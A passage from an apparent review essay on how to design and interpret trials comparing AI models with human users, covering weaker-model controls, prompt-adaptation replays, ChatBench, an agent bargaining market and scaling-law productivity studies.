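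Chen and colleagues also report that students who reached a correct solution spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. The Copilot figure covers all the time from start to finish, but the agent figure covers only the time students spent reading its work and writing instructions. With the agent's working time included, the average was 27.9 minutes. So the agent needed less of the students' attention but didn't save time overall. That is valuable to somebody with other work to do while the agent runs, though several students just waited.

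The comparison of times also covers only the successful sessions, five with Copilot and twelve with the agent, and at least seven students are in the second group but not the first. If the agent let weaker programmers succeed, or let people solve harder problems, the two averages are for different people or different work. The comparison of success rates includes all 20 students, so it doesn't have this problem.

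Here too, people's preferences did not depend only on how much a tool helped them. Students agreed that the agent let them do things they couldn't do before and took less mental effort. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, and on balance they would rather have gone on using Copilot (p = 0.04). They were used to Copilot, and some found the agent hard to control. One had not expected it to create ten files of more than a thousand lines each.

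Three of the four researchers had posts at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. Parts of the design worked against their product, since the students knew Copilot well and the researchers chose existing problems that OpenHands had failed to solve by itself. But the data problems favoured OpenHands, because they required collecting information from websites, which the agent could do directly. No student solved one with Copilot in the time allowed. With only 20 students and six problems, the size of OpenHands's advantage over Copilot is very uncertain.

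METR's 2026 pilot went back to varying the model, and its 1.8-fold speed-up is larger than either step in RealHumanEval. By the same measure, moving from CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b gave a speed-up of about 1.3, and moving from CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5 gave about 1.1. The difference may be due to a wider gap between METR's models. It may also be due to the task, because METR's participants spent up to eight hours on a single piece of research engineering, which gives a better model far more opportunity to save time than a six-minute RealHumanEval puzzle does.

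### Essays that resemble one another

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether people who write with the same model end up making the same points. In each session, one of 38 freelance writers wrote three short opinion essays on different topics, such as what students should learn at school. They wrote one alone, one with the base version of GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT. A base model has learned only to continue text, whereas InstructGPT was trained further on human feedback, which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. With either model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then take one or ignore them all.

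The researchers collected 100 essays in each condition. Writers used the two models similarly, asking for suggestions nine or ten times per essay and accepting them about 70% of the time. The model wrote about a third of the text. To compare content, the researchers had another model reduce each essay to a list of main points.

| Measure | Written alone | With base GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
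| Overlap between essays' main points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Main points that were distinct | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The essays written with InstructGPT had significantly more overlap and fewer distinct main points than either of the other sets. The differences look small, but about 2.3% of five-word phrases in the InstructGPT essays were repeats, compared with 0.9% in the essays people wrote alone. The repeated phrases tended to come from the essay question.

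Base GPT-3 supplied at least as much text as InstructGPT without significantly reducing the diversity of the essays. Without this comparison, the natural conclusion would have been that writing with AI makes people's work more alike. The GPT-3 result ruled out such a broad conclusion, so Padmakumar and He looked for a cause specific to InstructGPT. Its five suggestions resembled one another much more than GPT-3's did, with an average overlap of 0.20 against 0.11. The text that the writers contributed themselves was about as varied with either model. The similarity therefore came mainly from InstructGPT's text, and there was little sign that the model had changed how people thought about the topic.

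The study doesn't show that base GPT-3 is harmless. Its essays fall between the other two sets on all three measures in the table, and on the first they are about a third of the way from the solo essays to the InstructGPT ones. A larger study might have found a small but real loss. The p-values for overlap are also probably too low, because the tests treat the essays as independent even though each writer contributed several and every score depends on the other essays on the same topic.

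It is also uncertain whether human feedback caused the difference. Earlier research supports this explanation, having found that this kind of training makes a model's output less varied. But an experiment with one model of each kind can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effects of other differences between them. The cleanest test would compare the same model before and after the training.

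Base GPT-3 scores lower than InstructGPT on most benchmarks, the usual measure of a model's strength, but it did better on diversity. Researchers who plan to use a weaker model as a control therefore need to specify what it is weaker at and check that this is relevant to the outcome they measure.

### Helpful to the writer, or good to the reader

In another early experiment, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) had people do five kinds of task with one of four models. The models were the same base GPT-3; TextDavinci, a version trained to follow instructions; TextBabbage, a much smaller model with the same kind of training; and Jumbo, made by AI21 Labs. Comparing TextDavinci with TextBabbage mainly shows the effect of size, and comparing TextDavinci with base GPT-3 mainly shows the effect of instruction training.

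Two of the tasks involved writing, and neither had a group without AI. In the first, 39 people corrected a model's draft summaries of news articles. They rated how helpful the model was, and separate judges rated its drafts.

| Model | Words changed per summary | Helpfulness, rated by users (out of 5) | Drafts consistent with the article, rated by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 12.4 | 4.2 | 65% |
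| Base GPT-3 | 14.2 | 3.8 | 57% |
| Jumbo | 15.1 | 3.3 | 56% |
| TextBabbage | 16.3 | 3.4 | 89% |

The judges thought TextBabbage's drafts were by far the most accurate, but users edited them the most and found them much less helpful than TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied long stretches from the article, which seems to explain why its drafts contained few errors but were poor summaries to start from. Users also had to edit TextDavinci's drafts less as the session went on. The software gave each model the user's earlier corrections, and TextDavinci apparently made better use of them.

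The judges saw the models' drafts, not the users' finished summaries. So the results show which model reduced its users' work, but not whether the choice of model affected the final text. Users may correct a bad draft thoroughly but leave the mistakes in a plausible one.

In the second writing task, 32 people had ten minutes to write sentences that expressed a given metaphor. This time judges rated the finished work, and they approved of 88% of the sentences written with base GPT-3 and 78% of those written with TextDavinci. People also worked fastest with base GPT-3, at 36 seconds per sentence compared with about 44 for the other models, and accepted 71% of its suggestions compared with 51% of TextDavinci's. Yet the writers rated TextDavinci as slightly more helpful and were slightly more satisfied with what they had written with it. The differences in users' and judges' ratings were not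 statistically significant, so the results are at most a hint that a base model suits work where variety matters.

Examples from another task, conversation, fit what Padmakumar and He found. When Lee and colleagues asked TextDavinci for five replies to a person who had mentioned having a cat, all five asked for the cat's name. Base GPT-3's five replies were all different, though one made no sense. People rated TextDavinci higher on most qualities, but judged more of base GPT-3's replies to be specific to what they had said.

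The crossword task is the clearest evidence that trials shouldn't judge models by users' opinions alone. People found TextDavinci more helpful than the other three models on all five puzzles, but those who used it got significantly more letters right on only one puzzle and did significantly worse on another. The researchers suspect that its wrong answers were fluent and confident enough to persuade people.

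A model's score when working alone also didn't reliably predict how well people would do with its help. In a multiple-choice quiz, TextBabbage answered the fewest nutrition questions correctly by itself, but the people who used it tied for the best results on those questions. They could ask it for a relevant fact without asking it to choose an answer. Such reversals were uncommon. Overall, people answered 69% of questions correctly with TextDavinci's help and between 48% and 54% with help from the other models.

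### A control group with a chatbot that gives no forecasts

Padmakumar and He's experiment, which ran from March to July 2023, used the text-davinci-003 version of InstructGPT as the more advanced of its two models. By November, what appears to be the same model was the weak control in a forecasting trial.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked people to predict six numbers for the end of December 2023, including the exchange rate of the dollar against the rouble and how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that month. Each participant could consult a chatbot on a website made to look like ChatGPT. Chance decided which of three chatbots it was:

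- GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with instructions based on the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments;
- GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before;
- the much weaker DaVinci-003, with instructions to be a helpful assistant but give no forecasts at all.

The researchers recruited 1,152 people and analysed the forecasts of 991, after excluding those who failed an attention check or never used their chatbot. They scored each forecast by its distance from the truth, scaled to make the six questions comparable, so lower scores are better.

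| Group | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci-003, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, people with the superforecaster version had errors 0.21 (24%) lower than the control group's (95% interval 0.14 to 0.28), and people with the biased version had errors 0.25 (28%) lower (0.17 to 0.32). The two GPT-4-Turbo groups did not differ significantly from each other.

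One question explains much of the surprising finding that deliberately bad advice worked as well as good advice. The researchers had asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and many people seem to have confused it with the price. The biased chatbot led people to give vastly higher numbers, which happened to be nearer the truth. Without that question, the superforecaster version cut errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers decided on this analysis only after seeing the data, so it needs repeating with new questions.

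The trial's result about crowds also depends on the Bitcoin question. The median forecast of a large group is usually better than most individual forecasts, but that could change if everyone consults the same chatbot and makes the same mistakes. The group with the biased chatbot had the most accurate median forecasts of the three groups across all six questions, but the least accurate when the Bitcoin question was left out. Nearly a thousand people took part, but they all answered the same six questions, and recruiting more people would not have made the questions more representative. The confidence intervals reflect only the variation between people, so they understate how much the result might change with six different questions.

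### Capability or instructions?

The researchers give two reasons for using a weak chatbot instead of no chatbot. They wanted the control group to engage with the task as much as the others, since people with nothing to consult might rush through the questions. They also thought DaVinci-003 was about as capable as the free chatbots people could already use.

The first reason is good, and the matching websites served that purpose well. The second would justify using DaVinci-003 to represent what people already had, but not the instruction to give no forecasts, because a person using a free chatbot could at least have asked it for a forecast.

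Because of that instruction, the control group differed from the others in two ways. The table shows the average errors again, by model and instructions.

| | Instructed to help with forecasts | Instructed to give no forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.68 (superforecaster), 0.64 (biased) | Not tested |
| DaVinci-003 | Not tested | 0.89 |

The trial compares opposite corners of the table. If E stands for the average error with a given model and set of instructions, the difference splits into two parts:

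E(GPT-4-Turbo, forecasts) − E(DaVinci-003, no forecasts) = [E(GPT-4-Turbo, forecasts) − E(DaVinci-003, forecasts)] + [E(DaVinci-003, forecasts) − E(DaVinci-003, no forecasts)]

The first bracket is the effect of the better model, and the second is the effect of letting the chatbot forecast. For the superforecaster version they add up to −0.21, but the trial doesn't show how much each contributes. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their result combines the model's reasoning ability with how readily it discusses numbers.

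When the researchers put the questions directly to the two versions of GPT-4-Turbo, the one with biased instructions overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the superforecaster one by 20%. The biased version's forecast was further from the truth on all six questions. Yet people who used it comfortably beat the control group, whether or not the Bitcoin question is counted, so accurate predictions from the model can't fully explain the benefit. Perhaps any specific number, even a bad one, gives people something to argue with or stops them from making wild guesses. If so, much of the benefit may have come from letting the chatbot forecast, and DaVinci-003 might have provided some of it too. But GPT-4-Turbo could also have helped in ways that DaVinci-003 couldn't, for example by explaining what a question meant.

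Because no group worked unaided, the trial can't rule out that even the GPT-4-Turbo versions made people's forecasts worse than they would have been without help, though the researchers think this unlikely. The control chatbot seems more likely to have done some harm. A person who asks it for a forecast and gets none has wasted time and may put less effort into the next question. In that case the 24% figure would overstate what GPT-4-Turbo adds to unaided judgement.

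One more group would have separated the two explanations. A group given GPT-4-Turbo with the control group's instructions would have shown how much the better model adds when neither chatbot is allowed to forecast. A group given DaVinci-003 with the superforecaster instructions would have shown how much the better model adds when both are allowed to, which is closer to the choice a forecaster with an old chatbot faces. Either group would have needed only a change of settings on the existing website and about 330 more people, as many as in each of the trial's smaller groups.

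## How much of a better model's benefit depends on the user

In the forecasting trial, the researchers changed the model and its instructions together. Users given a better model can also change their instructions without meaning to, because they see what it can do and start asking for more. Part of the better model's measured benefit then comes from how its users write their prompts.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of a better model's benefit depends on the user in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They used models that generate images from written prompts, so most of their method can be applied directly to chatbots, but their numerical results can't.

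### Copying a picture

In December 2023 the researchers paid people online to prompt a model to reproduce a picture as closely as they could. Each participant saw one of 15 target images beside a window that looked like ChatGPT, and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. The model had no access to earlier attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. Of the 2,059 people who took part, 1,893 met the conditions for the analysis, such as finishing ten prompts.

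Chance decided which of three systems drew a participant's pictures, and participants didn't know which they had:

- DALL-E 2, an older model from OpenAI;
- DALL-E 3, its successor, with a hidden message that stopped most automatic changes to the prompt;
- DALL-E 3 with its default behaviour, in which GPT-4 silently rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it.

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target, as measured by CLIP, a neural network that places similar images close together. People using DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2 (95% interval 0.0104 to 0.0224). This difference is small, at 0.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen DALL-E 3 result would score higher than a randomly chosen DALL-E 2 result about 55% of the time.

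DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average than the other group's, and the difference grew over successive attempts. They were also more likely to refine their last prompt than to start afresh. Nouns and adjectives made up about half the words in both groups' prompts, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. Participants didn't know which model they had, so they must have been reacting to the pictures they got back.

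### Splitting the gain in two

To separate the model's contribution from the users', Jahani and colleagues ran the saved prompts again, or "replayed" them:

1. They ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.
2. They ran the same prompts on DALL-E 3. Only the model has changed, so the improvement is the model effect.
3. They ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Only the prompts have changed since step 2, so the further improvement is the prompting effect.

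They did all of this several weeks after the experiment and generated every image afresh, so that changes to the models in the meantime could not distort the comparison. If Q stands for the average score of a set of prompts on a given model, the total gain is:

Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts) = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

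Suppose the insurer has staff use either last year's model or the new one to write letters to customers, and grades the letters out of 100. It then runs each group's prompts on both models.

| | Run on the old model | Run on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from staff who had the old model | 60 | 66 |
| Prompts from staff who had the new model | 61 | 72 |

The total gain is 12 points, from 60 to 72. The model effect is 6 points (60 to 66), and so is the prompting effect (66 to 72). If the insurer buys the new model but its staff keep writing the same prompts, it gets half the benefit.

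The real experiment gave a similar result. The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of the gain, and the prompting effect made up the other 49%.

That even split is uncertain. The estimate of the model effect is precise because it compares the same prompts on two models, but the estimate of the prompting effect compares prompts by different people. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, so the users' contribution could be anywhere from almost none of the gain to almost all of it.

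The split also depends on which change comes first. In the insurer's table, changing the prompts before the model gives a prompting effect of 1 point (60 to 61) and a model effect of 11 (61 to 72). When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, those prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the DALL-E 2 users' own, a difference that could easily be chance. In that order, the prompts account for about 12% of the gain and the model for 88%. Both splits are correct, and they differ because more than a third of the gain appeared only when the better prompts and the better model were combined. The researchers' order, with the model changed first, is more useful to a buyer because a company gets the new model first and learns to write for it afterwards.

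### When software rewrites the prompt

By default, GPT-4 rewrites DALL-E 3 users' prompts to improve them, but in this experiment the rewriting made results worse. Although people whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote still did better than people with DALL-E 2, by 0.0069, they lost 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 (95% interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details nobody asked for or changed the meaning.

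Added detail is a fault when the task is to copy a picture exactly. It could help somebody who wants an attractive image but has only a vague idea of it, so the 58% is weak evidence about rewriting in general. It shows that the same model can have very different effects depending on the software that processes its prompts. Researchers who compare two models through their providers' services need to find out what each service does to a prompt before the model receives it, or they may attribute the rewriter's effects to the model.

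### Who gained most

Weaker performers gained more from DALL-E 3 than stronger ones. The researchers' regression relates the gains to participants' rank, and its coefficients match the average effects only if rank runs from 0 to 100. Read that way, it implies these gains:

| Participant's rank | Total gain | Model effect | Prompting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
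| 50th percentile | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 90th percentile | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The decline is statistically significant for the total gain and the model effect, but not for the prompting effect (p = 0.24). Jahani and colleagues take this to mean that people adapted about equally well at every skill level. But the estimated prompting effect falls at nearly the same rate as the model effect and is measured less precisely, so weaker performers may have gained more from adapting too.

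The researchers had predicted the narrowing gap from a simple theory. Let θ be the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort the user puts in. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

and each unit of effort costs the user k. A user who weighs quality against effort stops at a quality of 1 − k/(θs). The shortfall from a perfect result is therefore k/(θs), and doubling the model's capacity halves it. Someone with a shortfall of 0.4 gains 0.2, while a more skilled user with a shortfall of 0.2 gains only 0.1.

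The paper also states that a better model leads people to put in more effort, which the theory doesn't quite support. The best amount of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs), which rises with capacity only until quality reaches about 63% of perfect. Beyond that point, a user with a better model does best to stop sooner. A trial that measures only quality would then miss the part of the benefit that users take as saved effort. The ten compulsory prompts in this experiment limited how much effort anybody could save.

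### What this means for a weaker-model control

When both groups start a trial with the same prompting habits, the stronger model's initial advantage comes only from the model effect. The prompting effect appears later, as users adapt, if the trial lasts long enough. The insurer would see a 6-point gain on the first morning and a 12-point gain once staff had adjusted. DALL-E 3 users adjusted within 25 minutes, but they could see immediately what was wrong with each picture. A claims handler may not hear for weeks that a letter confused the customer, so adapting could take far longer than most trials last.

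Participants are usually more familiar with the older model, so the groups rarely start on equal terms. A company that tests a new model on prompt templates written for the old one gives the old model a similar advantage. Such a test measures only the model effect, and understates even that if the templates work around faults that the new model doesn't have.

When each person uses both models, those who start with the stronger one will carry their longer prompts over to the weaker one, where, judging by the replay, longer prompts make little difference. People who start with the weaker model will bring the habits they formed on it to the stronger one, and will get less from it until they adapt. These effects won't cancel out, so researchers should check whether the measured gain depends on which model came first.

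Researchers can run the same replay in a text trial if they saved the prompts and both models are still available. The replay is straightforward when one message produces the whole piece of work. In a longer conversation, each message responds to the model's last answer, so if the same messages were sent to another model, the later ones would respond to answers it never gave. Researchers could replay only the opening message, or have software write the user's messages after that.

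### The gap between models shrinks when people use them

For text, the best evidence on what users add or take away comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which gave the same questions to models alone, to people alone and to people with a model. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard benchmark. In the main study, 650 online participants each answered three questions unaided and nine with an unnamed "AI Chatbot", which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, chosen at random. Some participants could use the chatbot straight away, and others had to attempt each question alone first.

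The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times, word for word, with no limit on the length of its answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the gaps in percentage points. Its figures for participants cover only those who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Llama alone | Gap | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
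| Elementary maths | 99 | 88 | 11 | 92 | 86 | 6 |
| High-school maths | 85 | 64 | 21 | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| College maths | 73 | 41 | 32 | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 | 62 | 35 | 84 | 67 | 17 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 49 | 23 | 79 | 72 | 7 |

On average, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points. Among people who attempted each question before using the model, the gap was 5 points. A company choosing between the two models on benchmark scores would expect several times the benefit its staff might get.

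The gaps for single subjects are rough estimates. Without AI help, people who got Llama happened to score 3 to 12 points higher in maths than people who got GPT-4o, depending on the level, and 9 points lower in physics. Subtracting each group's unaided score raises the average gap in those four subjects from about 9 points to about 12, which is still only half the gap between the models alone.

The gap between the models shrinks when people use them, because the stronger model's results get worse and the weaker model's get better. People with GPT-4o usually did worse than GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a participant got a question wrong that GPT-4o, working alone, had answered correctly all 50 times. The model had given the participant the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. In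 most of them, the participant had not typed in the question exactly as written, and many had left out something essential, such as a number in a maths problem.

People using Llama, on the other hand, did little or no worse than Llama alone, and much better in moral scenarios. Llama made more mistakes, and people could sometimes spot them. They also sometimes got a right answer from Llama that it had hardly ever given on its own.

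The interface probably made the gap between the models smaller than it would be in many jobs. The site blocked people from copying and pasting the question, partly to discourage cheating. The researchers also argue that someone with a question of their own has no text to paste. That is true of a person wondering about a rash, but a claims handler has the claim on screen and can paste all of it. The stronger model would then have everything it needed, and the gap would move back towards 25 points. Mozannar and colleagues blocked pasting too, so their coding trial may also have understated what a better model adds.

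An early pilot of ChatBench with 100 people included a third model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between people using GPT-4o-mini and people using GPT-4o, and dropped GPT-4o-mini to collect more answers for the other two models. A pilot that small could easily have missed a real difference.

### Did the people and the models do better together?

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed results from 667 people who answered maths, physics and moral questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. After adjusting for each person's ability and each question's difficulty, they found that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama raised it by 23. The incremental effect of GPT-4o over Llama was therefore 6 points, about a fifth of GPT-4o's total effect.

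Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, a news article about the research, reports that people scored 56% unaided, while GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama alone 39%. On those figures, the 32-point gap between the models shrank to 6 points when people used them. People using Llama also scored far higher than either people or Llama alone, which Riedl calls synergy.

This is almost certainly a second analysis of ChatBench rather than an independent result. Chang and colleagues also tested the models by letting them reply only with the letter of an answer, which kept them from working through the problem. Averaged over the 396 questions, GPT-4o scored 71% this way and Llama 39%, the same figures that Northeastern University gives. When the models could work through the problems, GPT-4o scored 87% on the same questions and Llama 64%.

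The conclusion depends on which test is used to score the model alone. Participants who went straight to the chatbot got about 78% right with GPT-4o. That is higher than GPT-4o's 71% on one test, so the pair seems to do better than either alone. But it is lower than GPT-4o's 87% on the other, so these participants would have done better to submit whatever GPT-4o wrote in reply to the full question. With Llama they got about 69%, which is higher than both their unaided score and Llama's 64%, though the gain over Llama is much smaller than if Llama is scored at 39%, its result on the other test.

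Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that, in a later version of the analysis, people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. The strength of this evidence again depends on how the AI was tested alone. If the model could reply only with a letter, it might have solved some of those questions given room to reason.

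Answering questions well alone and answering them well with AI turned out to be distinct abilities. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with a chatbot, but no better alone. According to Northeastern University, some participants typed only "Help me answer this question" and never said what the question was. So when researchers test people beforehand so that they can run a smaller trial, part of that test should be done with a model, because a test of unaided skill will miss some of the variation that matters when both groups have AI.

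### Agents that bargain without their users

A user can make up for a weak model only while taking part in the work. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which users could not take part in the trading. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted to bargain. AI agents then traded real belongings for them, each with $100 to spend and no chance to consult the employee it represented.

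Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges. Participants didn't learn how the runs differed until they had filled in a survey.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku (p = 0.001). Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

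Whatever an Opus seller gains on the price, the buyer loses, and in the mixed runs some of those buyers were in the control group. These figures therefore don't measure what would happen if all the agents used Opus, because much of the price advantage would then cancel out. The same problem arises in any trial where the two groups compete, such as one in which job applicants or traders get different models.

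How people told their agents to bargain seemed to matter little. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. Participants chose their own instructions, so this isn't a randomised comparison. They also gave those instructions only once, before any trading, whereas Jahani and colleagues' participants could see each result and try again.

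People with the weaker agent mostly didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed) and only slightly less satisfying. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. With so few people, the share who would prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, so a fair number may have been able to tell which set of deals was better, even without knowing why.

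## Trials that assign people among many models

The result of a two-model trial can depend on a quirk of either model. CodeLlama-34b's slow replies, for example, may have affected people's results in the coding trial. If researchers assign people among a dozen models, one model's quirks matter less. They can also trace how results change as models improve, in addition to testing whether one model beats another.

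Ali Merali, of Yale University's economics department, has run two trials of this kind to look for a scaling law in people's work. In machine learning, a scaling law describes how a model's scores on technical measures tend to improve by a predictable amount when developers multiply its training compute by ten. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that these laws predict technical measures and not value to users. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although the model had improved about as much as its scale predicted.

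### From two points to a line

Imagine a graph with training compute along the bottom and the time people take up the side. Two models give two points, and any two points lie on a straight line. Thirteen models give a scatter of points, and a regression finds the line that fits them best:

ln T = a + b × log₁₀ C

Here T is the time a task takes, C is the model's training compute, and b is the slope, the change in log time for each tenfold rise in compute. If b is −0.093, a tenfold rise multiplies the time by e^(−0.093), or 0.911, a reduction of 8.9%. No single model serves as the control. The line gives an estimated incremental effect for any pair of models within its range, even a pair with too few users to compare directly.

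Random assignment supports only part of this, because chance decided which people got which model but not which models had more compute. Larger models tend to be newer, and they may have better training data, answer at a different speed or refuse less often. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists further training, the choice of data and the passage of time among the factors that weaken the relationship between a model's compute and its performance in use. The slope therefore describes how results vary across a particular set of models, and it may not predict what would happen if a developer retrained one of them with ten times the compute.

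The line is also fitted to only thirteen models. As with the six questions in the forecasting trial, recruiting more people would not settle whether a fourteenth model would fall on the line. Merali's standard errors treat every task as independent, so they leave out this uncertainty.

### Translators

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators through freelancing websites to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided, as a measure of skill, and then five more with one of thirteen models or with no AI, for a total of 1,800 tasks. Three experienced translators graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each text with an average grade of 6 or more.

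Of the 1,500 tasks after the unaided one, 1,392 involved a model, or about 107 per model. Translators took 601 seconds per text without AI and 414 with it, or 31% less time. Among those who had a model, each tenfold rise in compute saved a further 51 seconds and raised grades by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. The models spanned just over two tenfold steps in compute, so moving from the smallest to the largest saved a little over 100 seconds, compared with the 187 seconds saved by having an average model instead of none.

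Merali reports the 51 seconds as a 12.3% saving, which is 51 divided by the average of 414. That figure comes from a line fitted to seconds, which can't hold for long because the predicted time would reach zero after about eight more tenfold rises. A line fitted to log time, also in the appendix, gives a saving of 8.9% (95% interval 2% to 15%). This lower figure is comparable with Merali's later trial, which also uses logs.

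Translators who had been slow on the unaided text gained more from bigger models. Merali puts the time saved per tenfold rise at 21.1% for the slower half and 4.9% for the faster half, a ratio of more than four to one. In seconds, the savings were about 90 and 21, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). But Merali divided both savings by the same overall average time. The regression's coefficients imply that, with AI, the slower half averaged about 600 seconds per text and the faster half about 235. Measured against their own averages, the slower translators saved about 15% and the faster ones about 9%, a ratio of less than two to one.

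### Consultants, data analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) then tested longer and more varied work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most of them recruited through the research platform Prolific, after a screening survey that rejected about 90% of applicants. The study randomly assigned each person to one of thirteen models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or to no AI. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included writing a crisis plan for a skincare brand, working out whether a redesigned checkout page had raised sales, and building a project timetable in a spreadsheet. The pay was $15, doubled if an expert graded the work 5 or higher out of 7.

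The main result measures model progress by release date instead of compute. Each year of progress was associated with about 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04). Merali also splits the tasks into analytical ones, which people could do entirely in writing, and "agentic" ones, which needed outside tools such as spreadsheets or long PDF files.

| Tasks | Time saved per year of model progress | The same, adjusted for participants' backgrounds |
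|---|---|---|
| All | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| Analytical | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| Needing outside tools | 4.8% (not significant) | 9.6% (not significant) |

Merali concludes that progress is slower on tasks that need tools. The last column gives little support for that, because adjusting for background nearly closes the gap. Among people who had a model, the saving from extra compute was slightly larger on tool tasks, though neither figure was significant.

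There is better evidence that having any AI helped less on tool tasks than on analytical ones. Access to AI raised base earnings by $0.83 a minute on analytical tasks and by $0.18 on tool tasks (p = 0.05 for the difference). This is unsurprising, since participants had a text-only chatbot and had to operate the spreadsheet themselves. Models that open files and run code for the user have since become common, so the result is a poor guide to how much AI helps with tool tasks now.

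### The no-AI group at month zero

Merali measures release dates in months since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and gives people without AI a date of zero. The sample sizes in the appendix show that the release-date regressions include these people. Those regressions cover 477 tasks, while the matching regressions for AI users cover 316, so people did about 161 tasks, a third of the total, without AI.

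The line can then slope downwards for two reasons: people with AI are faster than people without it, and people with newer AI are faster than people with older AI. Only the latter is model progress. Suppose release dates were spread evenly from July 2023 to August 2025, roughly the range of these models. The average model then sits at 20.5 months, and the regression weights the two comparisons like this:

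Reported slope = 0.73 × (effect of any AI ÷ 20.5) + 0.27 × (slope among AI users)

The comparison between AI and no AI gets nearly three-quarters of the weight. Setting the slope among AI users to zero, as if a 2025 model helped no more than a 2023 one, would show how much this matters.

| Outcome | Effect of any AI | Monthly slope if all models were equally good | Monthly slope reported |
|---|---|---|---|
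| Base earnings per minute | $0.56 | $0.020 | $0.019 |
| Earnings per minute with bonuses | $1.06 | $0.038 | $0.037 |
| Grade on analytical tasks | 0.82 points | 0.029 points | 0.032 points |

The three reported slopes are almost exactly what the regression would produce if newer models were no better than older ones, so they can't serve as evidence of progress. A real improvement is still possible, since the comparison among models has so little weight that noise could easily hide one.

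Task time is harder to judge. If using any AI cut task time by 18%, regardless of the model's age, that alone would produce the whole 8% fall per year of model progress. Merali reports the effect of any AI on time in seconds, not in logs. The saving was 6%, or about 9% after adjusting for the task, and neither figure was statistically significant. The saving in log time was probably larger, because some people with AI seem to have finished very quickly. If it was only 9%, AI users' times would have to fall by about 15% per year of model progress to account for the rest of the 8%. The 8% could therefore overstate or understate how much time a model one year newer saves.

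Leaving the no-AI group out of the regression, as Merali did with the translators, would solve the problem, and so would keeping the group in and adding a separate term for having any AI.

### More compute or better algorithms?

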